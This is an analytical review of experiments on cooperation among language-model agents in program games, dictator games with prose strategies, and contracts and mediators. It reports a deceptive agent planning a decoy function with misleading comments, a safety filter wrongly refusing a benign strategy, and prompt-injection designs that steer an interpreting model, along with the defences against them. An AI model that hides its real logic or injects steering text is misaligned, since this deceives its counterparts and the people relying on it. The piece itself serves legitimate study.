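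The complexity of the code changed in opposite directions in the two games. The experimenters used two standard measures, one that counts the separate paths through a program and one that estimates how hard it is to understand from the number of its operations and variables. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both measures fell from one meta-round to the next, as agents gave up analysing code and settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, both rose steadily and then dipped slightly in the last meta-round. The rise makes sense, because a Coin Game program has to predict positions and compare routes, and a model can keep adding to that. The paper attributes the dip to the approach of the end, but its printed Coin Game prompt tells the model only which meta-round it is in, and not how many there will be. (The Prisoner's Dilemma prompt gives both numbers.)

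### A program from the Coin Game

In one Coin Game match against a payoff maximizer, a deceptive agent playing blue adapted its program for the ninth meta-round to the opponent's previous program. Its plan begins with a seemingly accurate description of that program, which heads for its own red coin unless the blue coin is at least two steps closer. Kimi-K2 noted in the plan that the program is fully predictable and ignores how its opponent makes decisions. The maximizer's program checks only whether the other agent's code handles the wrap-around edges, which makes no difference to the game.

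The plan was therefore to predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. It also included a deception. The function was to contain a decoy that looked like a simple coin-chasing rule, with comments to match, while the real decision took place in helper functions with harmless names. The finished function works roughly like this, in simplified form:

```
for each square the player could move to:
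    target = the coin the greedy rule picks for the opponent
    reply  = the opponent's square after one step towards target
    gain   = 1 if the new square holds the player's own coin,
             2 if it holds the opponent's coin
    loss   = 2 if reply holds the player's own coin,
             1 if it holds the opponent's coin
    score  = gain - loss
make the move with the highest score
```

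Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the function as a one-step minimax algorithm, a search that tries each possible move, works out the opponent's reply, and picks the move with the best result. The function receives the opponent's current code on every move but never uses it. Instead, it predicts replies with a greedy rule copied from what the opponent did in the eighth meta-round. If the opponent submits a different strategy in the ninth, the prediction will be wrong, and nothing in the function would detect the error.

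The search also fails because its prediction of the opponent's reply can never change which move scores highest. The greedy rule depends only on where the opponent and the coins are, not on the square the player is considering, so the predicted reply and the loss are the same for every possible move. As a result, the function takes the opponent's coin if it is one step away, otherwise takes its own coin if that is one step away, and otherwise makes the first move in its list. The copied rule also seems to have the colours reversed, since the function passes it the two coins in an order that sends the opponent after the player's coin first.

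The final function also lacks the planned deception. It keeps the harmless names but not the decoy or its misleading comments. The experimenters chose this single example because it was interesting, so it can't show how often Kimi-K2 made such mistakes. But it does show that neither a clever plan nor a complex program guarantees a function that carries out the plan. Some of the rising complexity of the Coin Game programs may come from code that does nothing.

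### Program equilibrium or ordinary reciprocity

In a program equilibrium, a player that switches to a worse-behaved program is punished within the same match. Tennenholtz's exact-copy program defects against a changed opponent before that opponent has moved. After the first meta-round in these experiments, most functions would not detect a change in the opponent's program. An agent that switched would face retaliation only after it defected, through tit-for-tat in the remaining rounds or a new program in the next meta-round. This is ordinary reciprocity, which does not require agents to see each other's code.

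The difference matters most at the end of a match. A program that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns slightly more against tit-for-tat than a second tit-for-tat program would, so two plain tit-for-tat programs are not a program equilibrium of the ten-round game. An agent that reads the defecting program afterwards can respond in the next meta-round, which may be enough to discourage such programs for most of the match. No response is possible after the tenth meta-round because it is the last, and both models have this information in their prompts.

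Programs that examine their opponent during play can close this gap. A participant in the 2014 tournament described one that does so by simulation. Shortened to ten rounds, it works like this:

1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. In round 8, simulate what the opponent will do in rounds 9 and 10 if both players keep cooperating. If it would defect in either round, or if the simulation does not finish, defect.
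3. Otherwise cooperate.

Two copies of this program cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 30 points each. An opponent that plans to defect in round 10 gets 21 points from the first seven rounds, then faces defection in the last three, where it can earn at most 1 point a round. Its total is at most 24, so it would earn more by cooperating throughout. Reading the opponent's code lets the program punish a planned defection before it happens, which it could not do from the record of moves alone. Kimi-K2's functions moved away from this kind of check as the matches went on.

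Visible code adds something to ordinary reciprocity even when only the model reads it, because the model can learn things the record of moves doesn't show, such as whether the opponent would have retaliated. But the opponent can rewrite its program before the next meta-round, so reading the code is more like carefully studying its past conduct than receiving a commitment. The same knowledge also helps an exploiter, as the Coin Game plan shows.

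Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not run matches with hidden code, so it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation depended on the agents reading each other's code. If agents who saw only each other's moves had cooperated as much, reciprocity alone would explain the result. Comparing the tenth meta-round with earlier ones would also help. Reciprocity between meta-rounds can't discourage a last-round defection in the tenth, because no meta-round follows it. If cooperation held to the end there, either the programs were checking each other or Kimi-K2 did not try to exploit the last round.

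The experiments do show that a language model can take part in a program game, in that it writes working functions and adjusts them to what it reads. They give much less support to the idea that models will find their way to program equilibria by themselves. Left to choose, Kimi-K2 wrote programs that cooperate in the way people's programs did in ordinary repeated tournaments. (When the experimenters told a different model to write functions that compare the two programs' code, it did so, but that was an instruction and not something it discovered.)

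### Which of the three types spreads

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics to work out which type would become common in a population that starts with equal shares of all three. If A is the payoff table and x is the list of current shares, the share of type i changes at the rate

growth of x_i = x_i × [(Ax)_i − xᵀAx]

where (Ax)_i is type i's average payoff against a random member of the population, and xᵀAx is the average payoff of the whole population. A type with a third of the population that averages 6, where the population averages 5, grows at a rate of 1/3 × (6 − 5), or one third. This is the continuous version of the step-by-step rule described earlier. It subtracts the population's average instead of dividing by it, which suits the Coin Game, where average payoffs can be zero or negative.

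In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over the whole population from any starting mixture that contained some of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive agents were both stable, and which one emerged depended on the starting mixture.

In the earlier example, tit-for-tat also needed a minimum share of the population to spread against constant defection, but only about 6%. The threshold can be much higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a 50-round match two cooperative agents earn 150 each and two deceptive agents earn 130 each. When the types meet, the deceptive agent earns 140 and the cooperative one 110. Cooperation then spreads only if cooperative agents make up more than two thirds of the population. In a half-and-half population it would die out, although everyone would earn more if all agents cooperated.

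The Prisoner's Dilemma results are mixed for safety, since cooperative agents can withstand a few deceivers but can't establish themselves in a population where deception is already the norm. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents do well in this game because tit-for-tat strategies are cooperative and easy to program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and time, which is harder to code.

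The stability of the cooperative population also depends on how well the other agents played. Over 50 rounds, the last-round defector earns 152 against a plain tit-for-tat player, two points more than a second tit-for-tat player would. A deceptive agent that reliably wrote such a program would have spread among the cooperative agents unless their programs guarded against it. So the deceptive agents, on average, did worse against cooperative agents than the last-round defector would have done against tit-for-tat. A more skilled agent with the same prompt might destabilize the cooperative population.

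The experimenters call the outcomes approximate program equilibria, but their calculation does not test for a program equilibrium. The "types" are three prompts, each of which led Kimi-K2 to write many different programs. Replicator dynamics shows whether a population using one prompt can resist the other two. To show that a pair of programs is in equilibrium, someone would have to search for a third program that does better against either of them. The last-round defector is an obvious candidate.

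The payoff table for the Prisoner's Dilemma came from 50-round matches, whereas the pairings described above used ten rounds. A longer match gives tit-for-tat more time to punish an early defector, so cooperation may be less secure in ten-round matches than this calculation suggests. Each pairing was also run only ten times, and if agents of different types often wrote similar reciprocal programs, the differences between their scores would be small and easily affected by chance.

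The Coin Game result is clearer, and more worrying for principals. Payoff maximizers win because they outscore the other types in a mixed population, but part of their score comes from playing cooperative agents, the opponents against whom every type scores highest. Once the cooperative agents disappear, the payoff maximizers meet only each other and score lower than they did while spreading.

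## Strategies written in prose or code and interpreted by a language model

In matches against copies of itself, Kimi-K2 could read only the opponent's previous program, not the current one. One way around this is for each player to write down its strategy and have a language model read the opponent's current strategy just before choosing a move.

When a language model interprets the strategies, nobody has to prove anything about a program or simulate it, and two authors can express the same rule in different words. A rule can also rely on ideas that are hard to program, such as whether another strategy is kind. But the players depend on the model's judgement. It may misread an honest strategy, and a dishonest author may write text that influences it. FairBot's author can plan for it to defect when it can't find a proof, but when a model misreads a strategy, its answer looks the same as a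 correct one.

### The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between itself and a recipient, who has no say. In Glass's version, each player submits a short prose document describing how it will act as dictator, and its decision can depend on the recipient's document. Every strategy plays every other in both roles, and also plays a copy of itself.

The dictator has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or takes them all. A player's payoff from v units is ln(1 + v), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Sharing gives each player ln 31 = 3.43, while taking gives the dictator ln 61 = 4.11 and the recipient ln 1 = 0. Each table entry lists A's total payoff, then B's, over two rounds in which each player is dictator once.

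| | B shares | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| **A takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

The two rounds together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Taking adds 0.68 to a player's total whatever the other does, but two players that share earn 6.87 each and two that take earn 4.11 each. In an earlier trial, the dictator could divide the 60 units into any whole numbers. By the same formula, two players that each kept 54 and gave away 6 would earn ln 55 + ln 7 = 5.95 each, more than if both took but less than if both split evenly.

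The whole gain from sharing comes from the logarithm in the payoff. If a player's payoff were the number of units it received, two sharers would each earn 60, the same as two takers, and cooperation would gain them nothing. Glass calls this curvature "load-bearing" for his cooperative conclusions, which apply to parties that value the first units more than the last. Two large firms that value every dollar equally would gain nothing from passing the same dollars back and forth.

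### Nine strategies and their scores

A language model that is not a player decides each round. Its prompt contains the rules, the dictator's document, the recipient's document, and an instruction to apply only the dictator's strategy and answer "share" or "take". Glass used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, for the main tournament. The tournament had nine strategies, totaling roughly five hundred words, and 81 rounds, including each strategy's round against itself.

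| Strategy | When it shares as dictator | Shares given | Shares received | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is neither selfish nor generous to selfish strategies | 3 | 7 | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with a strategy that always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.651 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient shares only with those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.298 |
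| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's decisions depend on whom it meets in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.864 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.076 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.432 |

Each strategy's total follows from the number of shares it gave and received. A strategy that took in all nine rounds as dictator and received nothing would have 9 × 4.11 = 37.00. Each share given lowers the total by 0.68, and each share received raises it by 3.43. Mirror gave eight shares and received eight, so its total is 37.00 − 8 × 0.68 + 8 × 3.43 = 59.05, calculated with unrounded terms. One share received offsets five shares given, so how other dictators read a strategy's document matters much more than how often it gives money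 away.

The two strategies that ignore the recipient's document finished last. Selfish received a share only from Generous. Generous received five shares, but Selfish and three conditional strategies took from it. The conditional strategies did so because Generous rewards defectors or because it does not respond to its recipient. The top three strategies received seven or eight shares each, and all of them took from Selfish.

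Mirror leads the coalition by only 0.05. The coalition gained 3.38 by taking in five rounds where Mirror shared, but lost 3.43 because Chivalry took from it. The coalition and Chivalry both share with cooperators and punish defectors, but they still take from each other. The coalition punishes unconditional sharers because their sharing sustains defectors, and Chivalry punishes anyone who harms an unconditional sharer. Each time the two meet, they score 5.51 less in total than if both had shared, even though each has read the other correctly.

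### Rules that refer to each other

Mirror shares if the recipient would share with Mirror. When the recipient has a similar rule, each decision depends on the other. Glass prints the model's reasoning for the round in which Mirror is the dictator and Universalizability the recipient. In outline:

1. Mirror's rule asks whether Universalizability would share with Mirror.
2. Universalizability's rule asks whether copies of Mirror would share with each other.
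3. Each copy of Mirror shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking fit the rule.
4. The model chose sharing because it regarded reciprocal strategies, such as tit-for-tat, as cooperative by nature. It therefore answered "share".

Glass acknowledges that step 4 does not follow logically. He suggests that the model is acting on the evident purpose of the rule's author, since someone who writes a rule about returning good treatment presumably wants it to lead to cooperation. Unlike FairBot's cooperation with its copy, which follows from a theorem, this outcome depends on how the model tends to interpret an ambiguous rule.

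Strategies can be worded to avoid this ambiguity. Chivalry, for example, depends on how the recipient would treat someone who always shares, and Mirror would plainly share with that player. In the tournament, one model interprets every strategy, so it probably resolves the ambiguity the same way for both sides. If two companies each used their own model, one model might settle on sharing and the other on taking. The first company would then earn 3.43 and the second 7.55, even though both models had interpreted their text faithfully.

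### What changed with the interpreting model

Glass had two other models decide the same 81 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The two models disagreed with Opus in different rounds, so at least two of the three models gave the reported answer in every round. Agreement of about 97% is a little less impressive than it sounds, because 32 of the rounds involve Generous or Selfish and need almost no interpretation. All five disagreements were in the other 49 rounds.

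The order at the top depends heavily on those five rounds. In one, the question was whether Chivalry should share with Conditional cooperator. A "yes" would have raised Conditional cooperator by 3.43, from fourth place to first. In another, it was whether the coalition should count Anti-exploiter as generous to selfish strategies. A "no" would have lifted Anti-exploiter from joint fifth to a tie with Mirror. So the tournament does not establish which conditional strategy is best, but no combination of the disputed answers would move Generous or Selfish out of the last two places.

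Claude Fable 5 also declined to decide eight rounds, all involving Chivalry's three-sentence document, because its cybersecurity safety filter wrongly flagged the text as dangerous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. An agent could lose a deal this way even if neither side did anything wrong.

### Which strategies spread

To work out which strategies would become common, Glass used a softmax rule instead of replicator dynamics. In equilibrium, the share of strategy i is

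f_i = exp(βR_i) / Σ_k exp(βR_k)

where R_i is its average payoff against a population with those same shares. The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect the shares. If β is close to zero, all strategies are about equally common, and if it is large, the strategies with the highest payoffs take nearly everything. The calculation starts from some mixture, works out new shares, and repeats until they stop changing.

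With β at 20 and equal starting shares, Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator end with a third of the population each, and Generous disappears. Glass then tried 2,000 random starting mixtures, and about 80% led to the same result. The other 20% led to a population of Mirror (30%), Chivalry (19%), Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous (17% each), in which the coalition has almost died out. In both populations, nearly everyone shares. Whether unconditional sharers survive depends mostly on how common Chivalry and the coalition are at the start.

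He also asked what authors should submit if they care only about the total payoff of all players. Generous, which always shares, is a poor choice even for them. When a block of such authors all submitted it, the total payoff ranked eighth of the nine possibilities, whether the block made up 5% or 50% of the population, because Generous sustains strategies that exploit it.

These results depend on the nine documents, which include only one outright defector and no disguised ones. Glass points out that no strategy can be best against every possible opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that recognizes that strategy and treats it badly. The calculation supports the narrower conclusion that when defectors are easy to identify, rules that refuse them do better than rules that don't.

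Oesterheld, who has run a small "open-prompt" Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that prizes for rank reward entrants for harming their rivals. He expects the effect to be minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma contests, where players have few ways to hurt each other at little loss to themselves. In the dictator game, taking instead of sharing adds 0.68 to the dictator's total and removes 3.43 from the recipient's, so it benefits an entrant who cares about rank far more than the payoff suggests. Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, having each play only the other group, and ranking it only within its own, so that lowering an opponent's score brings no advantage.

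### Text written to steer the reader

When a model reads the recipient's document before deciding, the recipient has a reason to write text that influences the model instead of describing a strategy. One way is prompt injection, which is text planted in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In *daniellc's shortform*, a forum user imagined the ideal entry for a Prisoner's Dilemma between prompts as one that defects but whose text the opponent's model takes as an instruction to cooperate.

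One reader raised the same objection at the launch of the dictator game, predicting that the most successful entries would make any model favour them, regardless of the opponent's strategy. The payoffs support this prediction. Suppose an entrant replaces Selfish with a document that always takes as dictator but persuades the model to have other dictators share with it. If all eight others share, it scores 37.00 + 8 × 3.43 = 64.47, well above Mirror's 59.05. Generous shares anyway, so the document would still win if its text worked against only six of the seven conditional strategies. The same model interprets all seven, so text that works against one might well work against most.

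The organizer responded by reading the submissions and rejecting clear attempts at prompt injection. The rules also forbid collusion, such as a secret phrase by which allied strategies recognize each other. As further safeguards, the prompt tells the model to follow only the dictator's strategy and presents the recipient's document as a list of numbered, quoted lines, which makes it look like data rather than instructions.

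There is very little evidence on how well these safeguards work. An early sample tournament on Glass's website includes a strategy called "tiger", whose text consists of a roar and a line announcing that it always outputs 60 for itself and 0 for the recipient. That line has the same form as the answer the model must produce, so a careless model might copy it. In *Round 4*, the dictator was an earlier version of Anti-exploiter, and the model kept all 60 units and gave tiger none. The dictator's rule requires that answer, but copying tiger's line would have produced it too. The model's written reasoning suggests that it understood the rule. *Round 14* is a better test because the dictator there always splits evenly. The model answered 30 and 30, so tiger's line did not override the dictator's rule. But tiger was not designed to deceive the model, and its one blunt sentence is a poor test of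 how a model would handle a skilled attack.

Screening the entries also removes the cases that would show whether the reader can be fooled. The agreement among Glass's three models measures how consistently they read honest documents, and a good attack might fool all three.

A human reviewer can catch an obvious instruction, but persuasive wording is harder to rule out. Anti-exploiter's test is whether the recipient's strategy "could" be described as kind, cooperative or generous. Conditional cooperator's document instructs the model to resolve plausible ambiguity in the recipient's favour. A warm, vague document might get shares from both and still pass review. To profit from this, its author would need wording that the model interprets as generous when the strategy is the recipient, and as grounds for taking when it is the dictator. The model makes these two judgements in separate rounds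 and does not compare them, so the procedure would not expose the inconsistency.

### Programs written in reply to a partner's code

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read one program and write another in response. In deep reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error, and each agent's policy, the rule that selects its actions, is a neural network. To respond directly to its partner's policy, an agent would have to feed the partner's whole network, perhaps millions of numbers, into its own. The partner would then need a still larger network to take that one as input. Two networks with quite different numbers can also behave identically, so the numbers are a poor guide to behaviour. Lin and colleagues avoided these problems by writing policies as Python code.

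Each policy is a function that receives the history of the game so far and returns a probability for each action. It does not receive the partner's code. The language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads that code beforehand and writes the function with it in mind. Lin and colleagues call the model an approximate interpreter, because it infers what a program will do without proving it. The two policies then improve in turn:

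1. Both agents start with an initial program.
2. Agent B's program stays fixed. The model reads it and writes a new program for agent A.
3. A test run checks whether A's program works, and any error messages go back to the model.
4. A and B play several games, and the model receives the record of situations, actions and payoffs.
5. A tool called TextGrad turns this feedback into written criticism and uses it to revise the model's prompt. The model then writes A's program again, and steps 3 to 5 repeat a set number of times.
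6. The agents swap roles, so that B's program now responds to A's.
7. After a set number of swaps, the method returns the pair of programs that earned the highest total payoff along the way.

Lin and colleagues tested this on three small coordination games and a foraging task. In each coordination game both agents choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. The hardest to learn by trial and error is the Climbing Game:

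| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents do best if both play 0. But against a partner that chooses at random, action 0 averages −6.3 for A and action 2 averages 3.7, so an agent that learns by experimenting will tend to give up on action 0. An agent that can read its partner's program does not have to experiment, because if the program always plays 0, the agent can see that it should play 0 too.

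The agents reached the best joint outcome almost immediately in all three coordination games. The final programs for the Climbing Game ignore the history and always play 0. Their comments address the other agent's model. One includes a commitment to cooperation and the request "Please match me." This is harmless in a game where both agents want the same thing, but a comment doesn't have to match what the program does, and an exploiter in a Prisoner's Dilemma could include the same words.

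The method was much less reliable in the foraging task, where two agents move around a five-by-five grid and can collect food only by loading it at the same moment. Some games came close to the best score Lin and colleagues observed, about 0.554, but the average fluctuated widely and fell in the later steps. The method returned the programs from step 16 because they had scored highest. Both of the foraging programs printed in the paper choose partly at random, apparently to avoid getting stuck. Both also guess where the partner is heading from its last five steps, even though the partner's code had been read beforehand.

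Lin and colleagues report no baselines, such as standard learning algorithms or the same model writing programs without seeing its partner's code. The games are small enough that o4-mini might have found the best action from the payoff table alone, so the results don't show how much reading the code contributed.

The games also leave out the problem of trust, since neither agent can gain at the other's expense. Lin and colleagues justify full disclosure of code on the grounds that nobody has an incentive to deceive in cooperative settings. Their method would behave quite differently in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both agents start with tit-for-tat and the model always finds the best reply, A's new program defects in the tenth round and earns 32 to B's 27. B then defects from the ninth round, which earns it 30. A then defects from the eighth, and so on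 until both programs defect throughout. The method would still return the pair with A's first new program, because its total of 59 is the highest. But B could earn 30 instead of 27 by changing its program, so the pair would last only if something outside the two agents held B to it.

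## Mediators and side-payment contracts in one-shot dilemmas

A side-payment contract or a mediator can hold two players to a bargain without either having to read the other's code. Both are easiest to understand in a Prisoner's Dilemma where two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0.

### A contract that charges the defector

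Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, work through a one-clause contract on this game, with every payoff lowered by 3. Under the contract, a player who defects pays the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. With the contract in force, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

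If B cooperates, A now earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Either player may still defect and pay the charge. Any charge above 1 would work, because in the original game defecting adds exactly 1 to a player's payoff whichever move the other makes.

Both players also have a reason to sign. If either refuses, they play the original game, both defect and each earns 1. If both sign, each can expect to earn 2.

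But the charge does not settle who gets the gain from cooperating. Suppose A writes the contract and adds a signing fee of 1, which B pays to A. Both still cooperate, but A ends up with 3 and B with 1. B would have earned 1 by refusing, so B's principal gains nothing from the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when one agent makes the offer, it can keep the whole gain.

### A mediator that cooperates only for pairs

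A mediator for the same game can follow a published rule. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. Each player now has three options, and the table gives A's payoff.

| A's payoff | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never earns A less than another move would, and it earns more if B also delegates, in which case each gets 2. The rule resembles Tennenholtz's exact-copy program, which cooperates only with its own copy, but the players just have to pick the same third party instead of submitting identical programs.

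The mediator gives players a slightly weaker incentive to cooperate than the contract does. Under a signed contract, a player earns more by cooperating than by defecting, even if its partner defects. A player that has a mediator and expects its partner to defect earns 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it gains nothing by delegating. However, the mediator can work where payment is impossible, because it never moves payoff between players.

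### Contracts among learning agents

Researchers first tested contracts of this kind on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Christoffersen and colleagues used games including Cleanup, where agents earn payoff by eating apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents all go for the apples, and the apples stop growing. Under a contract, one agent can pay another for each polluted square it cleans. Both benefit, because the cleaner receives the payment and the extra apples are worth more than that to the payer.

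Christoffersen and colleagues contrast this with two earlier ideas. Letting agents give away some of their payoff does not change a game's equilibria. Letting them make binding commitments to actions doesn't help in Cleanup either, because no agent would commit to cleaning the river without getting something in return.

They also proved that if the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts gives the highest possible total payoff. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. The proof relies on the proposer keeping the whole gain, which leaves it no reason to propose a contract with a lower total payoff.

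In the experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents trained for a million steps on the simple games and ten million on the complex ones. Standard training with contracts came close to the best total payoff in several games. A special training method came close to or beat a single controller that chose every agent's moves. A journal version with Haupt as first author followed in 2024.

Agents like these have to be built and trained for a particular game, whereas a language model can read the rules of a new game and play it immediately. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit Yocum and colleagues (2023) and Yan and colleagues (2024) with early tests of contracts among language-model agents, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Public Goods and games with many steps. Previous experiments had each tried one mechanism in one or two dilemmas. *CoopEval* compares mechanisms on the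 same models and games.

### The four dilemmas and the six models

Tewolde and colleagues used four games, in which each agent chooses without seeing the others' choices.

| Game | What the players choose | Each earns if all cooperate | Each earns if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 2 | 1 |
| Public Goods | Three players each keep 1 point or put it in a pot, which grows by half and is shared equally | 1.5 | 1 |
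| Traveler's Dilemma | Each names a number from 2 to 5; the lower one sets the price, and its author gets 2 more than that and the other player 2 less | 5 | 2 |
| Trust Game | One player invests or holds back; the other shares the returns or keeps them | 10 | 4 |

In Public Goods, a player gets back only half of each point it contributes. In the Traveler's Dilemma, naming 4 earns 6 against a player who names 5, and naming 3 earns 5 against a player who names 4. The incentive to undercut continues down to 2. In the Trust Game, a player who keeps the returns on a full investment earns 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

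The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each prompt told the model to maximize its own total points. It gave no name for the game and labelled the moves "A0", "A1" and so on, to stop models from reciting a well-known answer. The model replied with a probability for each move, and the software drew one. Every combination of models played every game under every mechanism three times, which came to more than 50,000 decisions. (Reputation was an exception, because there the partners had to change from round to round.)

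For mediators and contracts, a match went as follows:

1. Each agent designs a proposal. A mediator is a list of moves, one for each possible number of delegating players. A contract is a list of payments, one for each move, which the other players fund or receive.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and approves as many as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and chance decides ties.
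3. If the proposal is a contract, each agent decides whether to sign. The contract takes effect only if all of them sign.
4. The agents play the game once, under the contract or with the option to delegate.

Without the vote, every proposal would stay available, and two agents could delegate to separate mediators with identical rules. Each mediator would then defect because only one player had delegated to it.

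A contract sets one payment for each move, and these payments are the same for every player, so they cancel whenever all players make the same move. Because the contracts could not include a signing fee, the experiment could not show whether a shrewd proposer would keep the whole gain.

The other two mechanisms rely on the agents' records. Under repetition, the same players met for 15 rounds and saw the record of the previous three. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 80%, so the experimenters gave later rounds less weight in the score. Under reputation, each agent met a new partner in every round. One version showed the partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners.

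### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all four mechanisms. If a game has an equilibrium and some other combination of moves that every player prefers to it, each mechanism has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium with the payoffs of the better combination. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the chance of another round must also be high enough.

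In the proof's strategy for contracts, every player proposes the same suitable contract, approves only that one, signs it and cooperates. If any other contract wins, everyone defects. Under repetition, players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single defection gains a player 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, four later rounds follow on average, so defecting lowers the player's expected total payoff. It would raise that payoff only if the chance of continuing were below 50%.

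The theorem does not rule out universal defection, which remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under every mechanism. If all the other players refuse to sign a contract, one signature changes nothing, so a player might as well refuse and defect too. Christoffersen and colleagues' stronger result covers every equilibrium, but with an unequal division of the gains.

The guarantee is also weaker for repetition and reputation as tested. With only three rounds visible, the proof establishes a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, so the equilibrium may depend on threats that players would rather not carry out. Only mediators and contracts were tested with the full guarantee.

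### How much the models cooperated

Tewolde and colleagues rescale all payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The four middle columns of the table show the average payoff in each game on this scale. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models. Reputation has no entry there because its changing partners don't produce the payoff table that the calculation needs.

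| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |
| Reputation, simpler version | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
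| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best overall, but their lead over mediators came almost entirely from Public Goods. In the other three games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediators 0.77, and in the Trust Game repetition alone did better than either.

The number of players probably explains much of the difference in Public Goods. If only two of the three players contribute, each contributor earns 1, no more than under universal defection, and the third earns 2. A mediator therefore has to require all three to delegate, and cooperation fails if even one stays out. If each player independently delegates 90% of the time, both delegate in 81% of two-player games, but all three delegate in only 73% of three-player games. A contract also needs every player's signature, but once it is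 in force, each player does best to contribute even if another makes a mistake.

Replicator dynamics changes how common each model is but does not improve any model's play, so a score near 1.0 after selection means that the models left with large shares cooperate with one another. Under mediation, GPT-4o would earn only 0.25 against the final population. Without a mechanism, selection favors defectors, and GPT-4o loses share because it is the only model that sometimes cooperates. The direction of selection is good evidence that defecting gave no advantage among these six models under these mechanisms.

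### Why mechanisms that are equal in theory differed in practice

The theorem proves that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and turn that into a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate. Under reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, guess what it predicts and decide how to respond.

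The differences also follow from how much each player must assume about the others. Once everyone has signed a good contract, cooperating is each player's best move whatever the others do. Delegating to a good mediator is nearly as safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because no other move ever earns more than delegating, but no mediator can guarantee this in the Traveler's Dilemma or the Trust Game. In repeated games, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner will reward it and punish defection. With reputation systems, a player has to rely on strangers it will meet later to read its record and treat it accordingly.

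The models' behaviour under reputation fits this account. In their written reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases, far more often than under any other mechanism. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. They also did worse in the fuller version, which gave them more of the information that theory recommends.

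In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when the experimenters cut the chance of another round from 90% to 70%, the average payoff under the simpler reputation system rose from 1.32 to 1.54. A lower chance of future rounds should weaken the reason to protect a reputation, so this also suggests that the models were not reasoning about the future as the theory assumes. The same change made almost no difference under repetition.

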